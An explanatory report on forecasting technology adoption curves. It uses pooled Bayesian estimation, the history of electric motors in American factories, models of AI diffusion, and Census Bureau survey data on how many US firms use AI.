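Analogy uses only data from older products, and ordinary curve fitting uses only data from the new one. Pooled estimation uses both, and gives the new product's data more weight as sales come in. *New Models from Old* (Lenk and Rao, 1990) applied it to the Bass model using hierarchical Bayes, which has two layers of uncertainty. The first describes how much p, q and m vary from product to product. The second reflects that the forecaster has seen only a limited number of products, and so does not know the average or the spread exactly. Before launch, the forecast is that of a typical product in the group. Each new sales figure then moves it towards the new product's own behaviour.

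As a simplified example, suppose a new tool's adoption follows a logistic curve with a known ceiling of 100%, and surveys find that 3%, 6% and 14% of firms use it in years 1, 2 and 3. The log-odds are −3.48, −2.75 and −1.82, so they rise by an average of 0.83 a year. This is the estimate of the tool's speed, b, from its own data.

The estimate is shaky. If each survey's log-odds are typically off by 0.28, the slope through three yearly points has a standard error of 0.28/√2, or 0.20. Now suppose that older tools had an average speed of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between tools, and that the forecaster is sure of both numbers. The pooled estimate weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its uncertainty:

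- the tool's own data: 1/0.20² = 25
- the group: 1/0.10² = 100

The tool's own data therefore get 25/125, or a fifth, of the weight, and

pooled speed = 0.2 × 0.83 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.57

Keeping the level of the curve at the average of the three surveys, the forecasts for year 6 are:

| Source of the speed | Speed (b) | Firms using the tool in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's three surveys alone | 0.83 | 65% |
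| Pooled | 0.57 | 40% |
| The group average alone | 0.50 | 34% |

Two more surveys would reduce the standard error to 0.09 and give the tool's own data 56% of the weight. If firms really are adopting the tool quickly, the pooled forecast will catch up with actual adoption only around year 5, when more than a third of firms already use it.

Pooling helps most when the new series is short and noisy and the group is large and similar. Recorded music, where several hundred albums come out every month, comes close to this. *A Bayesian model for prelaunch sales forecasting of recorded music* forecasts a new album's sales from those of earlier albums and from what the record company knows before release. Goodwin and colleagues object in their review that the earlier albums' sales covered the same dates as the sales being predicted, so a forecaster could not have had all of that information in time.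 Few makers of appliances or software have hundreds of earlier launches to draw on.

The group's spread matters as much as its average. If the older tools' speeds had varied by 0.30 instead of 0.10, the group's precision would be only 11, the pooled speed would be 0.73, and the forecast for year 6 would be 56%. A varied group therefore does little to help or harm the forecast. A group is dangerous when its members closely resemble one another but not the new product. Suppose the ten older tools were all machines that firms had to install, and the new one is a program that anybody can open in a browser. The older tools' similar speeds would make the forecaster confident that speeds near 0.50 are normal, and the method would treat the new tool's fast start as mostly survey noise. The older electronics in the 1995 test were the wrong group for a similar reason, because their speeds came from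 a slower period.

Lenk and Rao used a variety of dissimilar products, and the 2014 review cites their work for the conclusion that forecasts are likely to be more accurate when the products in the group are fairly similar. However, limiting the group to similar products leaves fewer from which to estimate the average.

Gatignon, Eliashberg and Robertson (1989), in *Modeling Multinational Diffusion Patterns*, made p and q depend on national characteristics so that they could estimate a curve for a country where the product had not yet gone on sale. The characteristics included how mobile and cosmopolitan the population was and the role of women. But Peres and colleagues conclude from two decades of such studies that diffusion varies greatly between countries, even for the same product on the same continent. Countries that get a product later usually adopt it faster, perhaps because people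 there have already seen it succeed elsewhere. Pooling data from early countries would therefore tend to give too slow a curve for a late one, unless the model includes the delay.

Pooling is least reliable for estimating the ceiling. The example fixed the ceiling at 100%, but a ceiling of 30% fits the three surveys almost as well and lowers the year 6 forecast from 40% of firms to 23%. A pooled estimate of the ceiling therefore comes almost entirely from the group. Goodwin and colleagues doubt that older products can provide this estimate, because markets change size. They recommend using older products only for the shape of the curve and estimating the market separately.

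## Electric motors in factories

Norton and Bass could carry their coefficients forward because each generation of memory chips did the same job as the one before. But customers bought electricity first for light and then for power, and factory owners took decades to find out what electric power was good for. Economists treat electricity as a model case of a general-purpose technology, and AI forecasters often use it as their precedent.

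### Lamps and motors

Thomas Edison had a practical light bulb in 1879 and began selling electricity in 1882. Factories probably first used electricity to drive machines in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that Edison's company encouraged the use of motors because lamps burned mostly at night, so it could supply daytime customers at little extra cost.

Electric lighting and factory motors both spread slowly at first. Around 1900, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and motors made up less than 5% of the power capacity that drove factory machinery. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* discusses a 1990 article in which the economic historian Paul David emphasized this slow start and compared the dynamo with the computer.

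Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives horsepower figures for the rest of the motor curve. The last column shows the speed, b, over the period since the previous row. The Fisher-Pry model assumes that b is constant.

| Year | Motors (million horsepower) | All machine drive (million horsepower) | Motors' share | Speed (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
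| 1889 | 0.02 | 5.8 | 0.3% | |
| 1899 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 5% | 0.29 |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 18.6 | 25% | 0.19 |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 29.4 | 53% | 0.12 |
| 1929 | 33.8 | 43.2 | 78% | 0.12 |
| 1939 | 44.8 | 52.1 | 86% | 0.05 |

A Fisher-Pry line fitted to the 1899 and 1909 data gives 68% for 1919 and 93% for 1929, both about 15 points too high. A line fitted to 1909 and 1919 gives 80% for 1929, which is very close, but 93% for 1939, which is seven points too high.

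The speed fell partly because industries started at different times. Printers, clothing makers and textile mills adopted motors first because they needed clean, steady power, and printing and publishing had over a quarter of all motor capacity in 1889. Plants that used a lot of power had less reason to switch, since large steam engines were cheap to run. As with Ohio's corn districts, these staggered starts made total adoption rise more slowly than adoption within individual industries.

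The early figures are also uncertain. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) puts electricity's share of factory power at 10% in 1900 and 80% in 1930. A logistic curve through those two points has a takeover time of 37 years, compared with 31 years for a curve through Devine's figures for 1899 and 1929.

The spread of lighting could perhaps have predicted the speed at which motors spread. Census figures put electric service in 8% of homes in 1907, 35% in 1920 and 68% in 1930. Its growth from 3% in 1899 to 8% in 1907 gives a speed of 0.13. Applying that speed to motors, starting from their 25% share in 1909, gives 54% for 1919 and 81% for 1929. These figures are much closer to the actual shares than the forecast from the motors' own early growth.

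Some of this is luck. If 2% of homes had had electric light in 1899 instead of 3%, the speed would have been 0.18 and the forecast for 1919 would have been 67%. The two curves also shared fewer causes than one might expect. Homes mostly bought power from utilities, while in 1909 factories still ran 64% of their motor capacity on electricity they generated themselves. Home lighting also could not have served as an early indicator for factories, because by 1909 homes were well behind them.

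Lighting was an even worse guide to the effects of motors, because a lamp gave its full benefit on the day it was installed, while a motor gave most of its benefit only after the owner had rebuilt the factory.

### A motor for each machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use. Turning them took an estimated third to three quarters of the engine's power.

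Devine describes three ways in which manufacturers electrified this arrangement:

- **Line shaft drive.** A large motor replaced the steam engine, and everything else stayed. In a Connecticut textile mill, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
- **Group drive.** Several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady had 43 motors in about 40 workshops in the early 1890s.
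- **Unit drive.** Each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

By 1904 most engineers expected unit drive to take over for large tools, but it became the usual form only after the First World War. Toolmakers first had to redesign machines that they had always built for belts and pulleys, and factories had to wait for cheap power from utilities, which arrived mainly after 1914. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute most of the delay to factories' existing buildings and engines, which were still serviceable and unprofitable to scrap early.

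Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel was only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so this predictable saving was at most about 0.75% of total cost. Rearranging the factory brought far larger gains. With unit drive, machines could stand in the order of the work, cranes could pass where the shafts had hung, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, so the typical gain may have been smaller, but even a tenth of the reported gain would have been worth more than the coal saved.

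This is a serious problem for a forecaster using the threshold explanation, because a calculation made in 1890 from the prices of coal and motors would have left out most of the reason factories eventually switched.

National figures show how late the gains came. The table uses John Kendrick's productivity indexes for American manufacturing, which Devine reprints.

| Decade | Motors' share at the end | Change in output per hour worked | Change in output per unit of capital |
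|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1899–1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1909–1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1919–1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

Electric motors passed half of factory drive capacity before productivity growth sped up. David and Wright found that growth then sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a cause common to all of manufacturing. Industries that electrified more also tended to gain more output per unit of capital. But David and Wright point to changes in the labor market as a second cause. After the First World War and new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, and firms became more careful about whom they hired and kept. Motors therefore don't explain all of the productivity growth in the 1920s, and forecasting it would have required predicting American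 immigration law as well as the adoption of motors.

### Why the gains wait

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), whom David and Wright quote, turned this history into a general theory. They call general-purpose technologies "enabling technologies" because these technologies open up opportunities without supplying finished solutions. Their central idea is *innovational complementarity*. When the technology improves, the industries that use it gain more from their own inventions, and those inventions make further improvements to the technology worthwhile.

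Suppose, for example, that an industry's gain from motors is zT − T²/2, where z is the quality of the motors and T is the amount of redesign the industry does. The gain is largest when T equals z, where it is z²/2. With z = 1, the industry gains 0.5. If z doubles and the industry does no further redesign, it gains 1.5. If it also redesigns its factories to suit the better motors (T = 2), it gains 2. An industry that adopts when the gain exceeds its switching cost would now accept a cost four times as high as before. The ceiling on adoption has risen, partly because of redesign work that nobody had done when the first motors went on sale.

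Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also explain why this process tends to be slow. A motor maker benefits when its customers redesign their factories, but the customers pay for the redesign. Each industry benefits from better motors, but it has no reason to consider how its own demand for them benefits other industries. As a result, motor makers and their customers invest too little and too late. Some firms found ways to reduce this problem. In 1905, for example, the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering work for free.

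The theory explains why there is a delay but not how long it lasts. David and Wright worry that lists of general-purpose technologies, which now run from the waterwheel to the laser, have become too long. Forecasters cannot infer how quickly AI will be adopted from its classification as a general-purpose technology.

The *productivity J-curve* of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) describes how the delay appears in official statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a day. It moves ten of them to redesigning its processes, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable that the accounts do not record. Later all 100 return to production and make 120 units. Measured productivity is now a third above its low point, which overstates the gain because the statistics leave out the redesign that made it possible.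 Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, reports an estimate that counting such hidden investment puts American productivity 15.9% above the official level in 2017. Factory electrification only loosely fits the pattern of a fall in productivity followed by a rise. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then rose, but it had been falling since 1879, before factories had any motors.

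The J-curve gives forecasters a reason not to treat weak early gains as a sign that adoption will stop, but a technology that is not very useful would produce the same weak gains. The length of the dip is also uncertain. Barr cites lags of 20 to 30 years for major technologies, but assumes that a firm's returns from AI emerge over 24 to 42 months.

There is some direct evidence that AI users need time to learn. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in its *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get a successful response. Some of the difference may exist because people who got poor results gave up.

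### Where the standard curves go wrong

Electric motors in factories eventually followed a fairly ordinary S-curve, and a Fisher-Pry forecast made in 1919 would have been almost right about their share in 1929. But even a correct forecast of that share would have misled a company that made motors.

Until 1919, factories' drive capacity grew roughly in step with their capital stock. If a forecaster in 1919 had expected this to continue, and had known how much the capital stock would grow by 1929, the forecast would have been 25 million horsepower of motors, with motors providing 80% of drive capacity. This was about a quarter less than the 34 million horsepower factories actually had. Unit drive increased the capacity factories needed because each motor had to handle the peak load of its own machine. The combined capacity of these motors often had to be five to seven times that of a single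 group motor.

This also distorts motors' share of capacity. If a factory powers half its machines with a 100-horsepower steam engine and the other half with individual motors totalling 500 horsepower, motors make up 83% of the capacity but drive half of the machines.

The depth of adoption was even harder to measure, because nobody collected full figures on how factories distributed their power. Devine had to infer the rise of unit drive from textbooks, engineers' debates and the design of machine tools. The horsepower curve doesn't distinguish a motor turning an old line shaft from one built into a lathe. Measures of AI use have a similar limitation. Even the share of work hours in which people use AI doesn't distinguish a worker who pastes text into a chatbot from a firm that has rebuilt a process around AI.

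A total can also mislead because it combines uses that begin at different times. Suppose 30% of firms eventually adopt a hypothetical AI tool for drafting letters, with the midpoint of their adoption in year 6. Another 60% have no use for the tool until it can process orders, and their adoption reaches its midpoint in year 20. Both curves have a speed of 0.5. The last column shows a single logistic curve through the totals for years 2, 6 and 10.

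| Year | Drafting letters | Processing orders | All firms using the tool | Forecast made in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 15.0% | 0.1% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 10 | 26.4% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 26.8% |
| 14 | 29.5% | 2.8% | 32.3% | 30.0% |
| 18 | 29.9% | 16.1% | 46.1% | 30.5% |
| 22 | 30.0% | 43.9% | 73.9% | 30.6% |

The fitted curve has a ceiling of 31%, which is consistent with the data available in year 10. Order processing accounts for 0.4 points of the total, less than the sampling error of a survey of 5,000 firms. More surveys wouldn't help, because information about the later use does not exist yet.

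American job postings may already show something like this. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* fits a logistic curve to AI's share of postings, with a midpoint in 2030 and a speed of 0.13. At that speed, the share can't grow by more than about 14% a year, but it rose from 2.7% in March 2025 to 4.8% in February 2026, an increase of almost 80% in eleven months. Either a new kind of demand had begun or employers had started mentioning AI in more of their advertisements, and a single logistic curve can't represent either change.

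### Will AI take as long?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects on the economy will take decades to arrive, as electricity's did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and changing how people and organizations work. Better models speed up invention but not the changes in how people work. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, users and regulators also want a record of reliability, which takes time to build. Factory electrification is one of their main examples, because owners had to learn new layouts and new ways of managing before they benefited much from motors.

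One reply is that people can use AI through computers and phones they already own, whereas electrification needed power stations, a grid, motors and often new buildings. AI's early adoption has been faster than the personal computer's, which fits this reply. Britain's experience with electricity fits it too. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones, although they had started later. David and Wright argue that British firms caught up quickly because they could adopt a technology that others had already worked out.

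The reply is convincing about how widely factories adopted electric motors, but weaker about the gains, because the easiest way to electrify a factory was to replace the steam engine with a motor, which left most of the old system in place and achieved little. Britain's faster adoption didn't bring larger productivity gains either. Productivity in British factories grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, while in American factories it grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

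Another reply is that AI improves much faster than motors did. Barr cites research showing that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster towards the end. A more capable system may require less reorganization because it can take over a whole task instead of one step. Users seem to be delegating more whole tasks to AI. In Anthropic's *Economic Index*, the share of conversations in which they did so rose from 27% to 39%. Unlike motors, AI may also do some of the reorganizing, for example by writing the software that connects a firm's systems.

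But fast improvement can also slow adoption. A firm may put off rebuilding its processes around a model that will soon be out of date, just as farmers had reason to wait for better tractors. Whether Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable is right therefore depends mostly on how much of the reorganization AI can do itself. The factory precedent is good if people have to do nearly all of it, but forty years is probably far too long if AI can do much of it.

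David and Wright noticed that computers' share of equipment services had grown at almost the same rate as one type of factory motor did between 1899 and 1914. But they cautioned that "one cannot simply infer the detailed future shape of the diffusion path" from earlier cases, because it depends on decisions that people have not yet made.

### Stacked curves

Barr's solution to the moving ceiling is to add several logistic curves together, one for each wave of AI. The total is

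A(t) = Σ L_w / (1 + exp(−k_w(t − t_w)))

where L_w, k_w and t_w are the ceiling, speed and midpoint of wave w. A(t) is a score from 0 to 10 for how far one firm has transformed itself with AI, not a share of adopters.

| Wave | Ceiling (points) | Speed (per month) | Midpoint (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine learning and automation | 4.0 | 0.38 | 18 |
| Generative AI and agents | 3.5 | 0.42 | 36 |
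| Autonomous systems | 2.5 | 0.32 | 60 |

The stacked curve can slow down and then speed up again, which a single logistic cannot do. A forecaster can also revise one wave without changing the others. But the stacked curve has nine free parameters instead of three, or eight if the total ceiling is fixed at 10. Barr also lets advances in AI raise each wave's ceiling and bring its midpoint forward, which adds six more. Devine's motor table has only six rows, so even two stacked waves, with six free parameters, could fit it closely without any of the parameters meaning much.

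Barr also chose the numbers for the later waves in advance. At month 24 the score is 3.65, of which generative AI has contributed only 0.02. A single logistic fitted at that point would level off at about 4, whereas the stacked curve reaches 7.5 by month 48, and the whole difference comes from those assumptions.

Barr's adjustment for better AI has the same weakness. It multiplies an industry's ceiling by 1 + θ(C − 1), up to a maximum of 1.35, where C is an index of AI capability and θ is how strongly the industry responds. Barr sets C to 1 in 2020 in one place and in early 2024 in another. For healthcare, where θ is 0.31, the ceiling rises by 28% if C is 1.90, its early-2026 value on the 2020 scale, but by 8% if C is 1.25, the top of Barr's range for movements since early 2024.

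In the paper's main check, ten companies' scores in 2021 had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the later change in their profit margins. This is some evidence that the scores measure something real, but it doesn't test whether the stacked curve can forecast.

### Boom and bust

Roman and Bertolotti take a different approach in *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026). They let the ceiling depend on other technologies. In the simplest version, technology i has a level of development y, which grows logistically towards a ceiling u:

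dy_i/dt = r y_i (1 − y_i/u_i)

du_i/dt = σ × max(0, Σ y_k − y_i)

The sum runs over related technologies, so a technology that has stalled can start growing again when its neighbours develop. This is close to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's idea, and it adds only a rate, σ, and a network of related technologies to the logistic curve. In simulations, fast growth with weak links between technologies led to early stagnation, while slower growth with strong links lasted longer and reached a higher level.

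The full version adds supply, x, and investment, z. Investment creates supply, sales use up demand, and sales attract more investment:

dx_i/dt = b z_i − d x_i

dy_i/dt = r y_i (1 − y_i/u_i) − α x_i y_i

dz_i/dt = α x_i y_i − c z_i

Here b is the rate at which investment turns into supply, not the speed of adoption. If investment responds weakly and the links are weak, the market overshoots a little and then settles. With α at 0.001, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.005 produced irregular booms and busts, and demand eventually collapsed to zero.

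| Model | Free numbers | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3 | One rise to a fixed ceiling |
| Stacked curves, three waves | 9 | Renewed growth after a pause |
| Network, ceilings only | 4, plus the network | Ceilings that rise with related technologies |
| Network with supply and investment | 10, plus the network | Booms, busts and collapse |

The count for the network models is based on the unlikely assumption that every technology has the same rates. Giving each of the ten simulated technologies its own rates would multiply the count.

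Unlike the S-curves, the full model can represent a fall. It also separates investment from demand, which is useful for AI because spending could crash while use continues to grow. However, Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate the model's behaviour and did not fit them to data. Their comparison with the market for NFTs (digital collectibles that boomed in 2021) rests on a visual resemblance between the curves. Factory electrification shows no sign of boom-and-bust cycles. Motor capacity grew in every decade of Devine's table, including the Depression, though figures ten years apart would not show a short bust.

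Even if the model were correct, it would be of limited use for predicting when a crash will happen. In the boom-and-bust range it is chaotic, meaning tiny differences at the start grow until the outcomes have little in common. Two simulated markets whose initial demand differed by only 0.01 soon diverged, and no survey of AI demand is nearly that precise.

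## AI use by American firms and states

The Census Bureau has published a figure for AI use by businesses about every two weeks since September 2023, whereas Devine had one figure per decade for factory motors. Forecasters can therefore check an AI adoption curve against new data within months. The Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a sample of 1.2 million businesses. It contacts 200,000 of them at a time, so each business gets the questions about every 12 weeks. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, counts about 20,000 replies per survey in late 2025, or one in ten of the businesses contacted.

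### Two changes of wording

The Bureau has changed its main question about AI twice, which leaves three separate series.

| Dates | Use that the Bureau asked about | First figure | Last figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% | 10% |
| November 2025 to early October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| Since mid-October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2% | 25.0% (1 November) |

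The first figure is from *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, a Census working paper, and the 10% figure is from Goldschlag, who writes for the Economic Innovation Group. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the Census figures for the two later series.

The Census Bureau widened its question about business AI use in November 2025 because many firms had misunderstood it. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation. Some respondents assumed the question did not apply to them because they did not think of their business as producing goods or services. Others answered no, then told interviewers they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp, a business payments company, had argued for months that the official figure was too low. It also reports that a Census economist opposed the change because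 the Bureau would have to restart its data series.

Allen found that the new wording raised measured use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so no single multiplier can join the old series to the new one. But the speed of adoption hardly changed. With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds rose by 0.53 a year under the old wording and by about 0.50 a year under the new. When shares are low, increasing them all by the same factor raises the log-odds line without changing its slope much. Ignoring the break and drawing one line from 3.7% to 24.6% would give a speed of 0.70.

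The second change came in October 2026, when the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order. Willison (2026) compares the old and new questionnaires in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In the new question, the Bureau explains that SI was formerly called artificial intelligence and adds examples such as "SI-powered data analysis" and generative SI for coding.

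The new wording has had no visible effect so far. A logistic curve fitted to the 24 earlier surveys, with a ceiling of 100%, predicts 24.2% and 24.6% for the first two surveys under the new wording, and the actual figures were 24.2% and 25.0%. In health care and social assistance, the share fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the wording changed, but it had risen by almost three points in the previous survey, so the fall was probably noise.

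### A slowdown among large firms

In September 2025 the investment company Apollo Global Management published a chart of AI use by firm size. The chart showed that use among firms with at least 250 employees had peaked at about 14% in July and then fallen to about 12%. Gizmodo reported that adoption at large companies had declined, and Tech.co's *US Census Bureau* covered the news under the heading "AI Adoption Is Finally Slowing Down".

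Large firms account for only about 2% of replies, or some 440 per survey. A share of 13% among 440 firms has a standard error of 1.6 points. Apollo averaged six surveys at a time, which lowers the standard error to about 0.7 points, or 0.9 for the difference between two separate averages. A two-point fall is therefore about two standard errors. A fall that large would be unusual for a line chosen in advance, but less so for the most striking of seven lines on a chart that gets a new point every two weeks.

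The slowdown was at least partly real, since Allen found that growth had also slowed around the second quarter of 2025 in most of the five industries he examined. But firms did not expect it to last. In the last surveys with the old question, about 10% of all firms used AI and about 14% expected to within six months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

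The Bureau dropped the old question two months after Apollo's chart, so it is unknown whether AI use among large firms recovered by that measure. Under the new question, about 30% of large firms used AI in February 2026 and 40.7% in October. The new wording explains the higher starting point but not the ten-point rise that followed. A forecast that treated 14% as the ceiling would have been badly wrong within a year.

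### Two ceilings for the same data

The series that began in November 2025 has 24 surveys with the same wording. We can see how much the ceiling matters by fitting a straight line to the surveys' log-odds by least squares, once with a ceiling of 50% of firms and once with 100%.

| | Ceiling 50% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (b) per year | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Fitted share, mid-November 2025 | 16.7% | 16.8% |
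| Fitted share, early October 2026 | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Forecast for October 2027 | 32% | 34% |
| Forecast for October 2028 | 39% | 46% |
| Forecast for October 2031 | 48% | 79% |

Over the eleven months of data, the curves with 50% and 100% ceilings never differ by more than about a tenth of a percentage point, while individual surveys jump by up to 1.5 points. The forecasts are seven points apart after two years and 31 points apart after five. With a 50% ceiling, adoption reaches its midpoint in late 2026 and yearly gains then shrink, while with a 100% ceiling the gains keep growing until early 2029.

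Both curves fit less well than they appear to, because the estimated speed rose between the first 12 surveys and the last 12. It went from 0.39 to 0.65 a year with a ceiling of 100%, and from 0.51 to 0.91 with a ceiling of 50%. Growth was speeding up by more than a logistic curve allows, as it did in the early years of colour television. A line fitted to the last 12 surveys alone would put adoption in October 2028 at 54%.

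The differences between firms don't settle the ceiling on adoption either. In October 2026, AI use ran from 40.7% in the largest size group down to 21.1% among firms with five to nine employees, but it was 23.3% among firms with one to four. A costly machine such as the reaper would have spread from the largest farms down. Very small firms can evidently use AI without a large outlay, which is some reason to think that the ceiling is not low. Census Bureau figures from May 2026 suggest a lower ceiling. Only about 14% of retailers used AI, and about 17% expected to within six months. Even in the information sector, which includes software and publishing and led in AI use, 39.7% of firms used it and about 42% expected to within six months.

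### How good were the forecasts?

Since September 2023 the Bureau has also asked firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. In February 2024, 5.4% of firms used AI, and *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* reports that firms' expectations implied a share of about 6.6% by early autumn. Allen's growth figures imply that the actual share in September 2024 was about 5.7%. The forecast based on firms' expectations was therefore about 0.9 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been about 0.3 points too low.

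An S-curve would have forecast adoption much less accurately than a straight line. Use had risen from 3.7% to 5.4% in five months, which implies a logistic growth rate of about 0.95 a year if the ceiling is 100%. At that rate, adoption reaches 9% by September 2024 and about 20% by September 2025, twice the actual figure. A straight line through the same two points gives 12% for September 2025, two percentage points too high. The S-curve's error came more from its main assumption, that early growth is exponential, than from the uncertain ceiling.

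Firms were better at predicting the change of pace that followed. Goldschlag found that the share expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend. Actual use sped up about six months later, which a curve fitted to past adoption could not have predicted. The forecast firms made at the start of 2025 had proved about right by the middle of the year.

Firms' forecasts were also accurate after the Bureau widened the question. At the end of 2025, about 21% of firms expected to use AI within six months. In early May 2026 this forecast still looked too high, but use averaged 20.9% over the four surveys to the end of June. A forecast of no change would have missed by more than three percentage points.

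Firms' next forecast was too low. In the surveys from December to early May, the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months never went above 23%. The table compares these expectations with the forecasts simple methods would have given for 1 November 2026 using only the 12 surveys up to 19 April.

| Method | Forecast | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.8% | 5.2 |
| Straight line | 22.8% | 2.2 |
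| Logistic, ceiling 50% | 22.9% | 2.1 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 23.1% | 1.9 |
| Firms' own expectations | 23% at most | 2.0 at least |
| Actual share | 25.0% | |

All the methods except "no change" give nearly the same answer, and all are too low because growth sped up in the summer. At a horizon of six months a forecaster gains nothing from an S-curve over a ruler, and the choice of ceiling makes no practical difference. (The actual figure uses the "Super Intelligence" wording, but use had already reached 24.6% in the last survey before the change.)

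*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels of the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares firms' expectations of AI use with actual use from 2023 to 2026. AI use first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently about as expected. The bureau's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average error within two percentage points, with wide variation between industries. An error of two points is large for the early surveys, when fewer than one firm in ten used AI. TechInformed reports from the same study that firms in finance and professional services still underestimated growth at the end of 2025.

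Highfill and Samuels describe the pattern as a learning curve, which is plausible because a firm that has tried AI can better judge whether it will keep using it. But the better forecasts also came after the Bureau changed the question, and it may be easier for firms to predict whether they will use AI for some business function than for production. The national figures can also look accurate when individual firms are wrong. If 3% of firms plan to start using AI and don't, while another 3% start without planning to, the errors cancel.

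### Why other sources disagree

Around the end of 2025, estimates of the share of Americans or American firms using AI at work ranged from 18% to 78%.

| What the figure counts | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census survey) | 18% | December 2025 |
| The same survey, with firms weighted by employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI at work (the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming) | 41% | November 2025 |
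| Firms that paid for an AI product through Ramp | 46.6% | December 2025 |
| Share of workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives (Atlanta Fed survey) | 78% | November 2025 |

Allen compares three of these surveys and thinks most of the disagreement probably comes from who is in the sample. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56% of the jobs, and they use AI the most. A survey that gives every firm equal weight will therefore find less AI use than one that gives every worker equal weight.

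Weighting the Census figure by employees explains less than Allen suggests. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, it closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between the Census survey and the executive survey. The other 46 points must come from differences in the questions and in who answers them.

The worker survey also suggests that the Census survey understates AI use by firms. The share of workers whose firm uses AI should be larger than the share who use it themselves, because not everyone at such a firm does. Yet the Census survey estimates that 32% of workers are at firms that use AI, while the worker survey estimates that 41% of workers use it themselves, or 35% in the past week. Household surveys include government employees and others whom a business survey misses, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If 35% of workers used AI each week and were spread randomly across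 firms, about 99% of firms with ten employees would have at least one user. Users do cluster in certain firms and occupations, but only about 22% of firms with 10 to 19 employees told the Census Bureau in October 2026 that they used AI.

Many firms therefore probably answer no even though some of their staff use chatbots. Allen suggests several reasons. The Bureau first designed the question to pick up significant use, and respondents may still read it that way. Some don't know what their colleagues do, and 10 to 11% of respondents say so. The total includes these replies, which lowers the rate. In health care, for example, 27.6% of businesses said yes in early October 2026 and 63.0% said no, so leaving out the rest would raise the rate to 30.5%. Executives may instead overstate use, because many are under pressure to show that their firm is using AI.

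Ramp's figure has different faults. It counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that this misses free tools and AI features built into other software. It also counts firms that pay for a subscription nobody uses. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that the data cover more than 85,000 of Ramp's customers, and businesses that choose a newer payments company may well be quicker than others to buy AI.

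Despite these differences, the Ramp and Census figures grew at the same speed. Ramp's rose from 46.6% in December 2025 to 55.9% in September 2026, and the Census figure rose from 17.7% to 23.8%. With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds of both rose by 0.37 in nine months, or about 0.5 a year. This gives some support for using one measure's speed to forecast another, though nine months is a short time and the match may be luck. The worker survey's figure grew more slowly, from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, and its log-odds rose by 0.28 a year.

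The executives' curve is nearly complete at 78%, while the Census curve, at 25%, might have three quarters of its growth ahead of it.

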